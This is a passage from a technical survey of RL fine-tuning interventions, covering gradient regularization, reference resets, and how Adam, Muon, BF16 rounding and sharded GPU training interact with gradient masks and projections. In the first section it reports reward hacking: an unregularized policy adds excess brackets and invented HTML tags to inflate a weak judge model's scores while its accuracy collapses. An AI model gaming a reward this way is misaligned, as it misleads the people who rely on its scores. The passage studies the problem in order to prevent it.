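Ackermann and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they trained reward models on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences and then had it compare the final answers with reference answers. For GSM8K and MATH, the figures are accuracies on test problems. Gradient regularization replaced the KL penalty in every case.

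| Task and model | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
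| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| MATH, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 46.3% | 54.8% | not tested | 57.6% |

The gains were clearest with the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answer. Without regularization, the policy learned to add excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy collapsed. The GSM8K results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are averages over three seeds, and the lead of nearly 17 points over the KL penalty is far larger than the variation between seeds. But Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL coefficient or $\gamma$ for the mathematics tasks, so a better KL coefficient might narrow the gap.

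On AlpacaFarm, both gradient regularization and the KL penalty were tuned, and the entire 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline, including the reward model, was run three times. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but win rates ranged from 28.3% to 40.2% across the three runs. The quality of the reward model and the starting policy thus mattered more than the choice of regularizer.

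Rule-based rewards gave the model less to exploit. On GSM8K, a response could earn up to 3 points for formatting and 2 for a correct answer, and the unregularized model concentrated on formatting. With gradient regularization, the model formatted its responses slightly worse but answered more questions correctly. On MATH, the unregularized model's accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest questions kept improving. With regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call the unregularized model's pattern a form of reward hacking, but ordinary overtraining could produce the same pattern.

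Evidence from other groups is weaker. When Deng and colleagues used gradient regularization as a baseline for TDGA, the true reward fell to zero by the second epoch. In a personal project, *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B*, the model trained with gradient regularization scored 65.3% on a set of difficult science questions, against 64.1% for ordinary GRPO and 64.3% for the model before training. Those differences are within the variation between repeated evaluations.

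### Reference resets

A reference reset is simpler and may have a similar effect without a second gradient. It replaces the KL term's reference model with a copy of the current policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves from that copy rather than from the original model. The penalty stays in the loss, so training needs only one backward pass. *Scaling Up RL* introduces resets to stop the KL term from dominating the loss, and it resets the optimizer's state at the same time.

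Ackermann and colleagues interpret resets as an indirect form of gradient regularization. They reset the reference every 200 steps and found it important to keep training after the reward levelled off, because only then did the gradient norm fall substantially. On the summarization task, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion Qwen model, but made no difference for a 1.5-billion Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%). The Pythia result is well above the 58.4% that explicit gradient regularization reached in the comparison of its variants, although those runs may have differed in length. On AlpacaFarm, explicit regularization did better than resets for all three model sizes in the main comparison, but resets did better when the comparison was repeated with the most accurate reward model.

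A weaker KL penalty might seem to do the same job. If each round of training reached its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k\propto\pi_1\exp(kR/\beta),$$

where $\pi_1$ is the original model. This is also the optimum of a single run with the coefficient $\beta/k$, so five rounds at $\beta=0.3$ should match one run at 0.06. In the experiment, the two did earn similar scores from the reward model after 1,200 steps, but the resets earned a clearly higher true reward, as measured by a stronger reward model standing in for human judgement. Lowering $\beta$ gradually helped without closing the gap.

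*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty does not stop the policy from becoming much less likely to give its best responses. In one constructed example, the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. Training with exact gradients steadily raises the expected reward, but it also shifts probability to responses that are merely good, until the optimal response becomes exponentially rare and learning stalls, which the paper calls coverage collapse. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round while still letting the policy change a lot over many rounds. If each round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the policy always remains at least half as likely as the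 original model to give an optimal response. The paper's full guarantees, which also bound the number of training steps, apply to simplified models that learn only linear weights on fixed features.

Both mechanisms could operate together, but coverage collapse cannot explain the whole result on summarization. Huang and colleagues' theory has only one reward, assumed to be correct, so it explains how resets could help a policy earn more of that reward. It does not explain why two policies with similar reward-model scores differ in true quality.

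## What Adam, clipping and Muon do to a changed gradient

Masks, projections and auxiliary gradients produce a new gradient $g'$, which the optimizer then turns into a weight change. Most RL trainers use AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. AdamW can undo part of an intervention even when the code that changed the gradient is correct.

### Adam's update

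For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, the first and second moments:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g'_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,(g'_t)^2 .$$

Both start at zero, so Adam corrects for the missing history and then updates the weights:

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\Big(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}+\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\Big).$$

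Every operation acts entry by entry. $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the weight decay and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With the common values $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the first moment averages over roughly the last ten steps and the second over roughly the last thousand.

On Adam's first step, $\hat m=g'$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}=|g'|$, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size.

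### Constant factors cancel

If an intervention doubles every gradient from the start of training, Adam's $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both double and the update stays the same. Similarly, Fontana and colleagues prove that in GRPO-style methods without a KL term, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged if $\epsilon$ is negligible.

With a KL term or an auxiliary gradient, the factor matters again, because multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ and any auxiliary weight $\alpha$ by ten. The factor also matters when Adam's $\epsilon$ is large compared with $\sqrt v$. PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but some RL code uses $10^{-5}$, and RL gradients can be very small. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across a model's weights was about $2\times10^{-7}$ in RL,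 22 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. If typical values of $\sqrt v$ are that small, an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ would dominate the denominator, and doubling the gradient would nearly double the update.

Adam cancels a change in gradient scale only gradually. If a mask starts doubling steady gradients late in a long run, the first moment adjusts within a few dozen steps, but the second takes far longer, so the update is still about 1.76 times its old size 100 steps later.

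Relative factors within one gradient do remain, so a response with a factor of 2 still counts twice as much as one with a factor of 1.

### GRAFT's split moments

GRAFT's factors for flagged responses (0 for the retain adapter, 2 for the forget adapter) change each adapter's overall gradient scale, which Adam would cancel. Suppose a batch holds four target responses, two of them flagged, and no anchor responses. At every step, each response contributes a gradient of 1 to one weight in each adapter. The average routed gradient is 0.5 for the retain adapter and 1.5 for the forget adapter. Movements here are in units of $\eta$:

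| | Retain adapter moves | Forget adapter moves | Total due to unflagged responses | Total due to flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Split moments | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

With ordinary Adam, the unflagged responses account for all of the retain adapter's movement and a third of the forget adapter's. Training therefore reinforces them twice as strongly as the flagged ones, which is the imbalance the factor of 2 was meant to prevent.

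Ward and colleagues therefore compute the two moments from different gradients:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^{\,2}.$$

The routed gradient $g$ includes the factors 0 and 2, both of which are replaced by 1 in the unrouted gradient $\bar g$. For one adapter, let $S_U$, $S_F$ and $S_A$ be the summed gradients of the unflagged, flagged and anchor responses. Let $N_T$ be the number of target responses and $N$ the total number of responses.

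| Adapter | Routed gradient $g$ | Unrouted gradient $\bar g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | $(S_U+S_A)/N$ | $(S_U+S_F+S_A)/N$ |
| Forget | $(S_U+2S_F)/N$ | $(S_U+S_F)/N_T$ |

The rest of the step is standard AdamW. If the monitor flags most of a batch, the retain adapter takes a correspondingly small step. Ordinary Adam would eventually scale up the gradient from the few unflagged responses until the step was full-sized.

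The retain adapter's second moment needs $S_F$, the gradient of responses that are never allowed to move that adapter. A `detach()` mask with a factor of 0 never computes it. The trainer has to run the backward pass without the mask and keep the flagged microbatches' gradients in a separate buffer:

```python
# r = retain adapter, f = forget adapter
pairs = {
    "r": ((U_r + A_r) / N,     (U_r + F_r + A_r) / N),
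    "f": ((U_f + 2 * F_f) / N, (U_f + F_f) / N_target),
}
for name, (g, g_bar) in pairs.items():
    w, m, v = weights[name], m1[name], m2[name]
    m.mul_(beta1).add_(g, alpha=1 - beta1)
    v.mul_(beta2).addcmul_(g_bar, g_bar, value=1 - beta2)
    m_hat = m / (1 - beta1 ** t)
    v_hat = v / (1 - beta2 ** t)
    w.mul_(1 - lr * decay)
    w.sub_(lr * m_hat / (v_hat.sqrt() + eps))
```

Split moments remove Adam's usual limit on step size. Ordinary Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than $\eta$, because the numerator and denominator are computed from the same gradients. With split moments, if the gradients from flagged and unflagged responses repeatedly cancel for a weight, $\bar g$ is close to zero but $g$ is not, so the denominator is small and the weight can take a very large step. Logging the largest value of $|\hat m|/\sqrt{\hat v}$ would reveal this.

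### Leaving the permitted subspace

Suppose a projection keeps only the gradient's component along $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Adam's first step rescales both entries of the projected gradient to about the same size, so the step is close to $(1,1)$, ignoring the learning rate and overall sign. This step has a component of $-0.6+0.8=0.2$ along $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, the direction the projection removed.

That is only 2% of the step's squared length, but the share is larger in a big matrix. If the entries of the projected gradient are normally distributed, replacing each with its sign puts about 36% of the step's squared length outside the gradient's direction. When the permitted subspace is a small part of the whole space, nearly all of that 36% falls in forbidden directions.

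The error comes from the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the first moment is an average of permitted gradients, so it stays in the permitted subspace as long as the projection stays fixed. If the trainer recomputes the directions during training, as OGPSA does, the first moment also contains directions that were permitted earlier but no longer are.

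The usual remedy is to project the update instead of the gradient. For an input-side projection:

```python
old = w.clone()
optimizer.step()
w.copy_(old + ((w - old) @ U) @ U.T)
```

This covers everything the optimizer did, including momentum and weight decay. It works for a fixed subspace but not for routing, because routing has to treat responses separately.

### Tests of projection before and after the optimizer

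In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), agents that learned three video games in sequence forgot the earlier ones when Adam received projected gradients. Projecting Adam's output instead solved the problem.

*Towards Continual Learning* compared the options in a small supervised experiment. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned eight short completions, such as "The capital of France is Paris", in 60 Adam steps. The projection protected the strongest 99% of each matrix's singular directions on both the input and output sides. The researchers then measured how much the model's loss rose on four unrelated sentences.

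| What the code projected | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| Adam's update | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

Projecting both the gradient and the update did worse than projecting the update alone because Adam cancels constant factors in the gradient. Projecting the gradient shrinks its entries and therefore $\sqrt v$, so Adam enlarges what remains to a full-sized step. Projecting only the update leaves $v$ based on the full gradient, so the permitted part of the step stays small. Some of the advantage of projecting only the update may therefore come from smaller steps, although every version learned the eight completions.

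The method also worked in larger supervised runs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on four specialist subjects lowered its score on general benchmarks from 81.0% to 37.6% with AdamW alone, but only to 79.6% with a projected update. The model learned the new subjects about equally well either way.

The difference was smaller in a setting closer to RL. In *PMOPD*, Liu and Zheng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by on-policy distillation, in which the model samples its own responses and specialist teachers supply a target for each token. They used Adafactor, another optimizer that rescales individual entries. Average accuracy was 63.9% with no projection, 66.2% with projected gradients and 67.0% when they also projected the update. Despite the leak, projecting only the gradient gave about three quarters of the gain from projecting both.

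By contrast, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* that constraining the gradient prevented forgetting much better than constraining Adam's update. They fine-tuned adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model and recomputed the gradient of the loss on 48 old examples at every step. They then removed the part of the new gradient, or of Adam's update, that would have increased this loss. On old questions that the model had answered perfectly before training, it scored 97.8% with the gradient constrained, 7.1% with the update constrained and 5.4% with no constraint. On two further sets of old questions, the scores were 54.6% and 3.7%. Accuracy on the new task was about 92% to 93% in all these cases.

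Every constrained update met its condition within numerical tolerance, so a bug did not cause the failure. The condition restricts the update along only one direction in the adapter's weight space, and it guarantees only that a very small step would not increase the average loss on those 48 examples. Constraining the gradient before Adam also changes both of Adam's moments, and therefore all later steps. This might explain why it worked better than constraining the update after Adam, but Ma and colleagues did not isolate the cause. When they gave each category of old behaviour its own constraint, the version applied after Adam improved to 70.7%.

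The two groups protected different things. Projecting the update is the reliable way to enforce a geometric constraint. NSPO projects only the gradient, so it would need to project the update to obtain the guarantee that Niu and colleagues prove for plain gradient steps. Enforcing the constraint may not preserve the model's behaviour, however, so it is worth trying both gradient projection and update projection.

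### Momentum and weight decay

If a mask sets a weight's gradient to zero in the middle of a run, Adam's first moment shrinks by only 10% per step, so the weight keeps moving. After a series of steady gradients, it moves about as far as it would have in nine more ordinary steps.

Fontana and colleagues prove that momentum also weakens PPO's clipping, because it can keep pushing a token's probability in the same direction after clipping has zeroed that token's gradient. Their proof leaves out the KL term, which would still supply some gradient.

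Momentum may be a bigger problem in RL than in supervised training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the current gradient and the first moment had a cosine similarity of 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RL. If successive gradients are unrelated and equally long, the newest one contributes only about a fifth of the first moment's squared length, so a mask that starts at that step doesn't affect the other four fifths.

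Weight decay still shrinks masked weights because AdamW applies it directly to $\theta$, not through the gradient. At each step, the decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. In the 8-billion-parameter GRAFT run, where $\eta$ peaked at 0.000167 and $\lambda$ was 0.1, this shrinkage totaled at most 0.33% over 200 steps. A run of 10,000 steps with $\eta=0.0001$ and the same $\lambda$ would shrink a masked weight by almost 10%.

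PyTorch's optimizers skip a parameter whose `.grad` is `None`, but they apply momentum and weight decay when `.grad` is a tensor of zeros. Multiplying a gradient by zero therefore does not freeze the weights.

| Remedy | Suitable for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the parameter out of the optimizer | masks that always block whole tensors | cannot block single entries |
| Restore saved values after each step | fixed masks on single entries | needs a copy of the blocked values |
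| Project the update | fixed subspaces | cannot treat responses differently |
| Reset the moments | a mask or subspace that changes occasionally | discards the step-size history |
| Split the moments | routing factors | needs a second gradient and a custom optimizer |
| Use plain SGD | masks, projections and constant factors | needs a new, much higher learning rate |

A reset of Adam's moments must also reset its step counter $t$. If the counter stays high, Adam no longer corrects for moments that start at zero. The next step is about 3.2 times too large, and with a steady gradient the step size grows to about 6.5 times the correct value within ten steps. When only the permitted directions change, projecting the old first moment onto the new subspace is gentler than resetting it. The second moment can stay, because it affects only the scale of each entry.

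SGD changes the weights by $-\eta g'$, so it preserves every mask, projection and constant factor if weight decay is off. SGD's reputation for training transformers badly may not hold in RL. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with AdamW in GRPO training of three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. SGD had the higher average on mathematics and science benchmarks in five of six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, and trailed by 1.4 points in the other. On code, it raised the first-attempt success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter model by more than 8 points. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 questions, and none of the runs included a mask or projection, so using SGD with either is promising but untested.

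### Norm clipping

The order of masking and norm clipping also matters. Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the permitted responses have a summed gradient of norm 0.6, and the blocked ones have a perpendicular sum of norm 3. If the trainer measures the norm before masking, it gets about 3.06 and multiplies the whole gradient by 0.33. The permitted gradient shrinks to about 0.2, so the blocked responses, which were supposed to have no influence, have cut the update by two thirds. If the trainer masks first, the norm is 0.6 and clipping leaves the gradient unchanged.

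Adam would cancel a constant factor of 0.33, but the number of flagged responses varies from step to step. Steps with many flagged responses would therefore contribute less to Adam's moment estimates.

Masking before clipping only partly solves this for GRAFT, because a single norm over both adapters still includes the doubled gradient of flagged responses in the forget adapter, which can shrink the retain adapter's gradient. Clipping each adapter separately avoids that but changes the balance between them. With split moments, the same clipping factor should multiply $g$ and $\bar g$. If it multiplies only $g$, clipping also reduces the step size, an effect that ordinary Adam would mostly cancel. The choice matters more when the clipping limit is low. Ward and colleagues used a limit of 0.2 for their 8-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for their smallest.

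Projections can also come before or after clipping, and Liu and Zheng project before it. If an auxiliary gradient is added to the policy gradient before clipping, the limit applies to their sum, so a spike in either one makes clipping scale both down.

### Updates too small for BF16

Rounding can remove an update after the optimizer has computed it. The loss is permanent if the trainer stores its weights only in BF16, with no 32-bit master copy. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calculates that an update of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. In one such model, 88% of the weights in the part that produces actions were larger than that.

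Enlarging the gradient does not enlarge Adam's step, which stays near $\eta$. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the size of an update depends mainly on how gradients change over time. Gradients that keep switching sign average out in the first moment and give the smallest updates.

With a master copy, the trainer keeps the small updates, but the sampler usually receives rounded weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured the resulting delay. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.000001, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the sampler's weights changed at each step, and the sampler lagged behind the master copy by 50 to 150 steps. On one set of logic puzzles, a single optimizer step raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the sampler used 32-bit weights. With rounded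 weights, accuracy was still 19% after three steps.

The usual comparison of trainer and sampler probabilities does not reveal this lag, because the trainer also runs its forward pass on rounded weights. A developer who tests a mask on a full model for 50 steps could wrongly conclude that it has no effect. The lag affects adapters less because they use higher learning rates. At GRAFT's peak rate, a full-sized Adam step can change the rounded value of any weight below about 0.04.

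Rounding also breaks projections, because a small permitted change to the master weights may leave most rounded weights unchanged and move a few by a whole rounding step. The combined change to the rounded weights generally lies outside the permitted subspace. Masks on single entries still work, since a weight that stays constant keeps the same rounded value.

Gao and Gao propose rounding each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the exact weight, and computing the training loss on the same rounded copy. In 25 matched pairs of runs with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this method scored more than a point higher than ordinary rounding in 18, came within a point in 6 and did worse in 1, with a mean gain of 6.1 points. Both parts are necessary, since random rounding alone made training collapse on some tasks.

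### Muon

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster way to compute its update, names Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as large models trained with it. For a matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$, the update is

$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\operatorname{polar}(M_t).$$

If the singular value decomposition of $M$ is $A\Sigma B^{\top}$, then $\operatorname{polar}(M)=AB^{\top}$. Muon keeps the singular vectors of the momentum matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. This changes which interventions survive:

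| Change to the gradient, applied from the start | Does Adam preserve it? | Does Muon preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant factor on a whole matrix | no | no |
| Zeros at scattered entries | yes, apart from weight decay | no |
| Zeros in whole rows or columns | yes, apart from weight decay | yes, apart from weight decay |
| Fixed input-side or output-side projection | no | yes, apart from weight decay |
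| Different weights for different singular directions | no | no |
| Projection of all the model's weights as one vector | no | no |

A fixed one-sided projection survives because of how Muon computes the polar factor. It rescales $M$ to get a starting matrix $X$ and then repeats the step

$$X\leftarrow aX+b\,XX^{\top}X+c\,(XX^{\top})^2X .$$

Every term ends in $X$. If the gradients satisfy $GP=G$, then $XP=X$ at the start, and multiplying any of the terms by $P$ on the right changes nothing. The result therefore satisfies $XP=X$ too. Every term also begins with $X$, so the same argument covers output-side projections. In the earlier two-by-two example, the projected gradient was

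$$GP=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{polar}(GP)=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices give zero for the protected input $(1,1)$. NSPO's projection should thus fit Muon better than Adam.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but implementations usually run this loop in 16-bit precision. Rounding introduces small components in the forbidden directions, and the loop enlarges them because it raises small singular values toward 1. Projecting the result again removes them.

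Scattered zeros do not survive. If a mask blocks the bottom-right entry, Muon might receive

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{polar}(M)=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.89\\0.89&-0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocked weight now moves half as far as the largest entries. The sparse masks that trained a random 1% of the weights would therefore have to be applied to Muon's update instead of the gradient. A mask that zeros whole rows or columns can still be applied to the gradient because it is a one-sided projection.

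Muon removes TDGA's weights on singular directions. If a gradient has equal strength along two perpendicular directions and TDGA scales them by 0.75 and 0.25, Muon sets both to 1. The result is roughly an unweighted projection onto the trusted directions.

GRAFT's factors have the same problem with Muon as with Adam. Muon gives the matrices in both adapters full-sized updates regardless of how many responses the monitor flags, and it has no second moment to split. Scaling each update by the ratio of the routed to the unrouted momentum norm might restore the balance, but this has not been tested.

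Projecting the update after Muon has computed it works, at least in supervised training. In *Towards Continual Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with Muon on the same four subjects. Its score on general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to an average of 43.2% without the projection, but only to 79.8% with it. Its accuracy on the new subjects averaged 76.5% without the projection and 75.4% with it.

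## Changing gradients that are split across many GPUs

Muon needs a whole weight matrix to compute its update, and so does any intervention that decomposes a gradient. But in large runs, each GPU usually keeps only a slice, or shard, of the summed gradient. Whether a mask or projection can run on one shard alone depends on how the training system splits the gradient.

### How each system cuts the gradient

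In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own responses. The GPUs then run an all-reduce, which adds their gradients and gives each GPU the total. Gradient-changing code written for one GPU still works if it runs after the all-reduce, because every GPU makes the same change to the same gradient.

Sharded data parallelism saves memory by having each GPU store and update only part of the weights. As *Rethinking PyTorch Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) from First Principles* explains, a GPU then needs only the matching part of the gradient for its optimizer step. A reduce-scatter therefore replaces the all-reduce. It sums the gradients across GPUs and gives each GPU only its slice of the total. Before computing with a layer, the GPUs run an all-gather to assemble the layer's full weights from the slices.

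FSDP2, the second version of PyTorch's FSDP, splits each weight matrix by rows across the GPUs. With 8 GPUs, each one holds 512 rows of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), each call to `fully_shard` forms one group of weights, usually a transformer layer, and FSDP2 reduce-scatters a group's gradients as soon as the backward pass finishes with it. Each GPU therefore briefly holds a full-size gradient for the layer, but this gradient covers only that GPU's own responses, and the gradient for the whole batch exists only as slices spread across the GPUs.

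DeepSpeed, another open-source library, shards training state in three stages, according to its *ZeRO* documentation. Stage 1 splits the optimizer state, stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the weights. Stages 1 and 2 pack the parameters into flat buffers. Stage 3 flattens each parameter and cuts it into equal pieces, so a cut can fall in the middle of a row.

Megatron's distributed optimizer also uses flat buffers. It lays the gradients end to end, divides them into buckets and assigns each GPU an equal stretch of every bucket. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.distrib_optimizer* warns that these cuts ignore parameter boundaries. Suppose 8 GPUs share a bucket that holds a 4,096-by-14,336 matrix followed by 4,096 normalization weights. The first GPU gets 512 full rows of the matrix and the first 512 entries of the next row.

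This buffer is full-size on every GPU. After the reduce-scatter, only the GPU's own stretch of it contains the total, and the rest still holds gradients from that GPU's responses alone. Code that reads a whole matrix from `main_grad` therefore gets a mixture of the two, which has the right shape and raises no error.

Other schemes divide the model's computation. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, and each GPU computes the gradient of its own block, so no GPU ever has the full gradient. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs, and expert parallelism does the same with the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model. Context parallelism splits long responses by token, so even a single response's gradient is spread across several GPUs as partial sums.

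| System | Where it cuts | Full-size gradient on one GPU | Summed gradient on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | nowhere | yes | all of it |
| FSDP2 | between rows | briefly, for its own responses | some rows of each matrix |
| ZeRO stage 3 | anywhere in a flattened matrix | briefly, for its own responses | a piece of each matrix |
| Megatron's distributed optimizer | anywhere in a bucket | until the reduce-scatter, for its own responses | a stretch of each bucket |
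| Tensor parallelism | between rows or columns | never | one block of each matrix |
| Pipeline or expert parallelism alone | between layers or experts | yes, for the layers or experts it holds | the same layers or experts |

### What each operation has to exchange

Under row sharding, each GPU $b$ holds some of the rows of a gradient $G$, written $G_b$. To apply an entrywise mask, each GPU multiplies $G_b$ entrywise by the same rows of the mask, which requires no communication between GPUs. An input-side projection $GP$ also requires no communication, because it transforms each row separately, so each GPU can compute $G_bP$ by itself.

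An output-side projection mixes rows from different GPUs. If the GPUs cut the basis $U$ in the same way as $G$, then

$$U^{\top}G=\sum_b U_b^{\top}G_b,\qquad (UU^{\top}G)_b=U_b\,(U^{\top}G).$$

Each GPU computes its own term of the sum, a matrix with $K$ rows for a rank-$K$ projection and one column per input. An all-reduce adds the terms, and each GPU multiplies the total by its own rows of $U$.

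| Operation | Exchange under row sharding | 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Entrywise mask | none | 0 |
| Input-side projection | none | 0 |
| Output-side projection of rank $K$ | all-reduce of a $K$ × inputs matrix | 164 KB for $K=10$ |
| Dot product of two gradients | all-reduce of one number | 4 bytes |
| Singular value decomposition | the whole matrix | 67 MB |

NSPO's gradient projection needs no communication under FSDP2. At rank 10, TDGA exchanges about 1/400 as much data as the full gradient contains. An 8-billion-parameter model has more than 200 matrices to project, so packing their small products into a few all-reduces is more efficient than starting one for each matrix.

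When a projection removes only a few output directions, GPUs exchange less data if the projection is computed as $G-QQ^{\top}G$, where the columns of $Q$ span the removed directions. If a projection keeps 4,000 of 4,096 directions, the GPUs exchange 96 rows instead of 4,000.

In FSDP2, `.grad` is a DTensor, PyTorch's type for a tensor whose pieces sit on different GPUs. Calling `to_local()` returns the piece on the current GPU:

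```python
# once, for an output-side basis U
rows[w] = distribute_tensor(U, w.device_mesh, w.placements).to_local()

# every optimizer step, after the last microbatch
g = w.grad.to_local()                  # this GPU's rows

# input side
g.copy_((g @ U) @ U.T)

# or output side
s = rows[w].T @ g                      # K x inputs
dist.all_reduce(s, group=shard_group)
g.copy_(rows[w] @ s)
```

`distribute_tensor` splits the basis by the same rule as the weights, which matters when the rows don't divide evenly. With 100 rows on 8 GPUs, seven GPUs hold 13 rows and the last holds 9. When a small adapter matrix with 64 rows is split across 128 GPUs, half of them hold no rows but must still join the all-reduce. The code uses `copy_` to edit the gradient in place. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization*, which documents a trainer named xorl, recommends in-place edits because they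 preserve the layout information attached to the gradient.

For a dot product over all the weights, as in OGPSA, each GPU sums the products over the slices it holds, and a single all-reduce adds these partial sums. If there are several reference gradients, the same all-reduce can carry one number for each. Any condition on the dot product has to use the total. Suppose two GPUs hold partial dot products of +2 and −5. The total is −3, so the gradients conflict and the trainer should project. If each GPU tests only its own partial sum, the second projects its slice and the first does not, and the result is neither the original gradient nor the projected one.

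A developer can also change the cut to suit the projection. The `shard_placement_fn` argument of `fully_shard` accepts another dimension, and cutting by columns makes output-side projections local:

```python
fully_shard(layer,
    shard_placement_fn=lambda p: Shard(1) if p.ndim == 2 else None)
```

The number of columns must then be a multiple of the number of GPUs. This split would suit TDGA, but not a method that projects the gradient on both sides, since one of the two projections always needs communication between GPUs.

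### Flat buffers and tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits some matrices by outputs and others by inputs. Megatron's names are confusing in PyTorch because PyTorch stores one row per output. `ColumnParallelLinear`, which Megatron typically uses for the query, key, value and MLP input matrices, splits the stored matrix by rows. `RowParallelLinear`, which it typically uses for the attention and MLP output matrices, splits the stored matrix by columns.

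| Operation | Flat buffer | Split by outputs | Split by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrywise mask | none | none | none |
| Input-side projection of rank $K$ | only for rows cut between GPUs | none | all-reduce, outputs × $K$ |
| Output-side projection of rank $K$ | all-reduce, $K$ × inputs | all-reduce, $K$ × inputs | none |
| Dot product | one number | one number | one number |
| Singular value decomposition | the whole matrix | the whole matrix | the whole matrix |

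Splitting a layer by inputs also complicates NSPO's preparation. $KK^{\top}$ contains products between different parts of the layer's input, but each GPU holds only its own part, so it can't compute those products. Recording the inputs on an unsplit copy of the model avoids this problem.

With flat buffers, each GPU can apply a fixed projection to its own full-size gradient before the reduce-scatter, because the projection is linear. Each GPU then projects the whole matrix instead of an eighth of it, but the code doesn't have to handle rows split between GPUs. Megatron's option for overlapping communication with the backward pass has to be off, because otherwise the reduce-scatter of a bucket starts before the projection can run.

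When FSDP2 and tensor parallelism both split a matrix, each GPU may hold a rectangular block of it. An output-side projection then needs a sum over the GPUs that hold the same columns, and an input-side projection needs a sum over the GPUs that hold the same rows. An all-reduce over all GPUs would add products that belong to different parts of the matrix.

Dot products and norms of gradients have to include each weight only once. Tensor parallelism usually copies the normalization weights onto every GPU in the group. With four GPUs, counting all the copies doubles the norm of their gradients.

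### Controls in FSDP2 and DeepSpeed

Some hooks that work on one GPU stop working under FSDP2. During the backward pass, PyTorch computes gradients for temporary full-size weights, so a tensor hook registered on the sharded weight never runs. A post-accumulate hook does run, after FSDP2 has added the GPU's slice of the summed gradient to `.grad`.

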